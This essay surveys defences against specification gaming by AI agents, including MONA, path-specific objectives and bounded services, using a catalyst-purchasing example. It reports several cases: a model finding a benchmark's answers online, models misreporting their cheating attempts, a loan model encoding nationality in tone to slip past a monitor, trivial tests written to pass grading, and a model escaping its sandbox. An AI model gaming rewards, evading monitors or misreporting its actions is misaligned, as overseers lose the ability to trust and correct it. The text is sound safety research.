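The catalyst company might hope to avoid all this by asking only for a formula. Its first system was easy to trust because it had only the company's data and a screen. If the chemists now give that system a computer, web access and a week to search, it will still reply with one line of text, but it may reach that answer through actions they didn't foresee.

The chemists score the reply by its content, C(q, a). But a system that acts during its search is choosing among policies, so training or search that rewards the score favours

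π* = argmax_π E[C(q, a_π)],

where a_π is the answer that policy π eventually produces. C depends only on the formula, yet the system is now selecting actions by their effects, with a high-scoring formula as the effect that counts. As with the examiner's answer key, a formula copied from a rival's private files would get full marks, and would beat honest chemistry that failed.

Something similar has happened with a model that only had to answer questions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by Anthropic from March. While taking a test called BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was in and then found the test's answers on the internet. Someone who saw only its replies could not have told these answers from ones it had researched.

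The form of the output therefore doesn't limit what a system does to produce it. As with a proof search, the chemists have to confine the search separately, with restrictions that can withstand a system that may spend hours looking for a gap. They also need a record of the system's actions that it can't edit, because its own account may leave out what they most need to know. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

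## Training systems to act in ways people can foresee

Restrictions and records help with a system that already looks for gaps. Developers could also change the training so that a system gains nothing from actions its overseers can't foresee but remains free to find answers they can't. One such method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), presents it as a way to prevent specification gaming that takes several steps. Overseers can easily miss an early step, which can look harmless because it only sets up a high score later.

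### What an action gets credit for

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. In situation s_i, training pushes the system toward

a_i = argmax_a { r(s_i, a) + E[r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + …] },

where r(s_i, a) is the immediate reward for action a and the later terms are the rewards at later steps. MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's forecast:

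a_i = argmax_a { r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a) }.

Here r_I is the immediate reward. The approval, r_A, is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it leads to.

Suppose the catalyst company trains its purchasing system on tasks in which it makes an enquiry and then buys something. A manager scores each enquiry in advance, and the saving counts as the reward for the purchase.

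| Enquiry | Manager's score | Later saving | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the usual suppliers for quotes | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Register with an auctioneer | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours the auctioneer even though it includes the manager's score, because the large saving outweighs the manager's doubts. MONA favours the quotes as long as the manager finds it unclear why a catalyst buyer would register with an auctioneer, even if the manager doesn't know that the auctioned platinum may be hazardous waste. At the second step MONA still rewards the saving, so the system learns to take the cheapest quote.

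### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards at each step for both. In a coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same expected output, so a nearly useless program could pass. With MONA, the model's programs did worse on its own tests but better on a separate set of good tests.

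In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why training steered the model away from trivial tests, since a trivial test can be as correct as a thorough one. Lindner thought the grading model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, despite its instructions. Otherwise, MONA would have rewarded both kinds about equally, and training would not have had this effect.

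In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant, a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an otherwise identical English applicant as having very little disposable income. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

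The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still concealed nationality, presumably because it was already reluctant to discuss it. Removing the penalty would therefore not have prevented the concealment.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid game in which a program is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so a program that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes. The MONA program pushed in only one box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the program had to plan further ahead to do well, but there was still a planning horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera.

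These are small, artificial tests. In the coding task, for example, the model was prompted to write incorrect solutions so that training would have something to improve. The results show that MONA can remove a specific incentive, but they don't show how well it would work for an agent that spends a week on research.

### Approval that depends on results

Approval has to come from judging the plan, not from measuring its results. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this by changing how they scored the rewritten loan applications. They gave each one to a separate model with fixed weights and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The model in training soon began to hide nationality in the tone again, and the other model's decisions varied with the tone. The rule against using results resembles LawZero's consequence invariance, although MONA does reward immediate results.

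Better forecasts can bring the problem back. If the overseer based approval on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. Filan observed that the most dangerous overseer knows enough to see that an action will lead to a high score but not enough to see that it will do so in a bad way. The catalyst manager would be in this position after learning that the system's odd ideas usually save money.

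Filan also raised Ngo's objection that an overseer who reads the first paragraph of a book may approve of it because they imagine the finished book selling well, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner conceded that such a policy could score best even under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it because no later reward would lead the system there. His argument is plausible for a system that starts out without such plans, but much less so for one that already has them.

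MONA also does not prevent gaming within a single step, such as flattering the overseer, so the length of a step is important. Lindner suggested judging an agent's approach to a research task after an hour, rather than its result after a day, and more generally choosing the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe. An hour might have been too long for OpenAI's long-running model, which found a way out of its sandbox in about that time.

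People also need to decide where each step begins and ends. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models rewarded for the share of correct steps in their solutions to math problems. Depending on the scoring formula, the models either split simple operations into many tiny steps or put the whole solution into one step.

### Later work on scoring steps

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) went back to the published data from the grid game. Systems given ordinary training had blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while those trained with MONA never blocked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA runs used ideal approval, calculated from a strategy known to be good. Heath replaced it with approval from classifiers that had learned from examples, which is closer to what a real overseer would have. The best version never blocked the camera either, but it behaved as intended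 only 11.9% of the time.

Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the program had probably not learned the task. It seldom got a box into the hole, which makes these runs a poor test of whether learned approval prevents cheating.

Approval also takes a lot of work. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation, and each added reward gives the system something new to exploit. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reduces this work by using a general-purpose model that can score every step of every training run without training on the task. But it adds these scores to methods that also reward the final outcome, a combination that still favoured the auctioneer in the catalyst example.

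It may help if training values each step by the lowest reward from then on, instead of by the sum. The survey cites evidence that this substantially reduces gaming. The quotes would then score 3 and the auctioneer 1, because a large saving could no longer make up for a doubtful enquiry.

### Rewarding only permitted routes

Designers sometimes know in advance which means they want to keep a system from using. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They train the system only on the effects of its actions that don't come about through changes to the delicate part.

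For the catalyst company, the delicate part might be a supplier's finances:

```
A ──────► S ──────► U
│         ▲
└──► Z ──┘
```

A is the system's action, S the price the company pays, U the saving and Z the supplier's finances. The system can lower the price directly, by negotiating, or it can push the supplier into bankruptcy so that its stock goes to auction. A path-specific objective cuts the arrow from A to Z and scores each action by

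score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)].

Z_ā is how the supplier's finances would have developed if the system had taken some default action ā, such as placing the usual order. The system therefore earns nothing from bankrupting the supplier. It can still bid for a refinery's platinum if the refinery fails for unrelated reasons.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a program that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the program could push them into the river. An ordinary program pushes them in. The path-specific objective scores every action as though the person stayed put, which makes the short path worthless, so the program takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the program takes the short path.

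Drawing such a diagram takes a lot of knowledge. Designers have to divide the world into variables, know which affect which, and at least partly observe the delicate ones. They also need to estimate what would have happened under the default action. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments generally can't determine how much of the reward came through each route, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Deciding which variables count as delicate is partly an ethical choice.

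*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw such diagrams themselves and revise them as they work. This saves labour, but a diagram can't exclude a route it doesn't show. The method is therefore best suited to ruling out means that people have foreseen, whereas MONA can discourage an action just because the overseer doesn't see the point of it.

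Training can remove a system's incentive to cause an outcome, but the system may still cause it by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward. In a simulated news service, a path-specific objective, which didn't reward the system for changing users' tastes, slowed the drift in those tastes with little loss of accuracy. But users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat.

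### Many bounded services

Another approach is to divide the work. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that AI could provide general ability through many separate services, including one that develops new services. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In his EA Global talk (2018), Drexler described agents as useful products of such a technology, but not central to it.

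The catalyst company could use one service to propose formulas, another to check regulations and a third to fill in order forms for approved suppliers. The first service could propose any formula, however original, but the ordering service could do almost nothing original. The laboratory where GPT-5 could output only recipes worked in much the same way.

One objection is that joining services recreates an agent. If a scaffold passes outputs from one service to the next until the catalyst bill falls, the combined system chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. Drexler replies that a system of services has a different structure from a single agent, and need not maximise any overall utility even if each part is rational. He also acknowledges that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

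The loan experiments suggest one such condition. The separate decision-making model was not trained to cooperate, yet it and the summarising model used nationality together once training rewarded the summaries based on the final decision. When a single model learned both steps under MONA, the steps did not work together in this way. So the number of parts may matter less than whether anyone trains or selects them by their joint result. If a company tunes each service to lower the annual catalyst bill, the services together could become the kind of agent the company meant to avoid building.

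Agents don't always end up cooperating, though. Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried out signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 to indicate a high limit, but never settled into collusion. The researchers suspect problems with the training setup, so this is weak evidence that separate agents are safe.

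Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) covered in January, still holds that structured workflows can direct superintelligent abilities without autonomous agents. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* points out that he says little about when people would want agents. This gap matters more now that companies use agents for so much of their work.

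### The cost of requiring foresight

All of these methods require somebody to understand an action, a route or a task in advance, so they exclude means that nobody can evaluate beforehand, including good ones. For example, if the refinery's platinum was clean and legal to store, the company lost 4 points of savings by asking for quotes.

Some restriction on systems seems unavoidable. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) cites a formal result that designers can't prevent specification gaming without limiting either what the system may do or how it optimises. The paper's method reached the best possible returns in its tests, so restriction need not always reduce performance.

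Whether it is worth the cost depends on how badly unforeseen means can go wrong. Suppose they save 4 points more than familiar ones when they go well, and lose 100 points when they go badly. If q is the share that go badly, excluding them pays when

100q > 4(1 − q),

which is when q is above 4/104, or about one in 26. The difficulty is that nobody can estimate q well for methods that nobody has thought of. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. Given what agents have done since, that judgement deserves another look.

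The loss in performance also depends on how good the overseer is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onward, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. If approval reflects the best possible play, MONA finds the best policy. Real overseers fall well short of that, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

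Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and commentators seemed to begin to understand it. A good amateur would probably have rated it poorly, but a top professional might not have. Filan proposed training a Go program on approval from an amateur-level player to see how far the program could surpass that player.

Lindner expects that such systems could become much better than people, because judging an idea is easier than having it. He often sees excellent research proposals that he would not have thought of. But people can misjudge proposals, as the *TASTE* comparison suggested.

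### When an explanation is enough

A system that avoids novel actions can sometimes recover the lost benefit by explaining its idea to people. The purchasing system could report that a refinery is auctioning used platinum, estimate the price, and mention the waste rules that might apply. The manager could then phone the regulator, buy a kilogram to test, and approve the bid. People could examine this novel answer before anyone acted on it, and bidding would be a familiar means by the next auction.

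An explanation helps when people can check it without relying on how convincing it sounds. Filan notes that some of the openings Go programs play look bad until a person sees about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts 200. Those ten moves serve as an explanation that a good player can test, and the company's 212-step plan has no equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this makes the agent more likely to game the score within that step, since a persuasive explanation earns approval whether or not it is true.

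MONA's overseer gives approval during training, so the need for approval is less of an obstacle to fast work. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer could devote a whole research project to judging a single step. A hospital's security specialists could spend months scoring a defensive system's responses to simulated intrusions, and the system could then use the approved kinds of response within seconds.

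When an intrusion is unlike anything in training and there is no time to ask anyone, the system must either improvise or use a familiar response, such as disconnecting the computer that controls the ventilators. The hospital can't approve in advance a response to an attack nobody has imagined, but it can make the familiar response safer, for instance by keeping hand-operated ventilators beside the beds.
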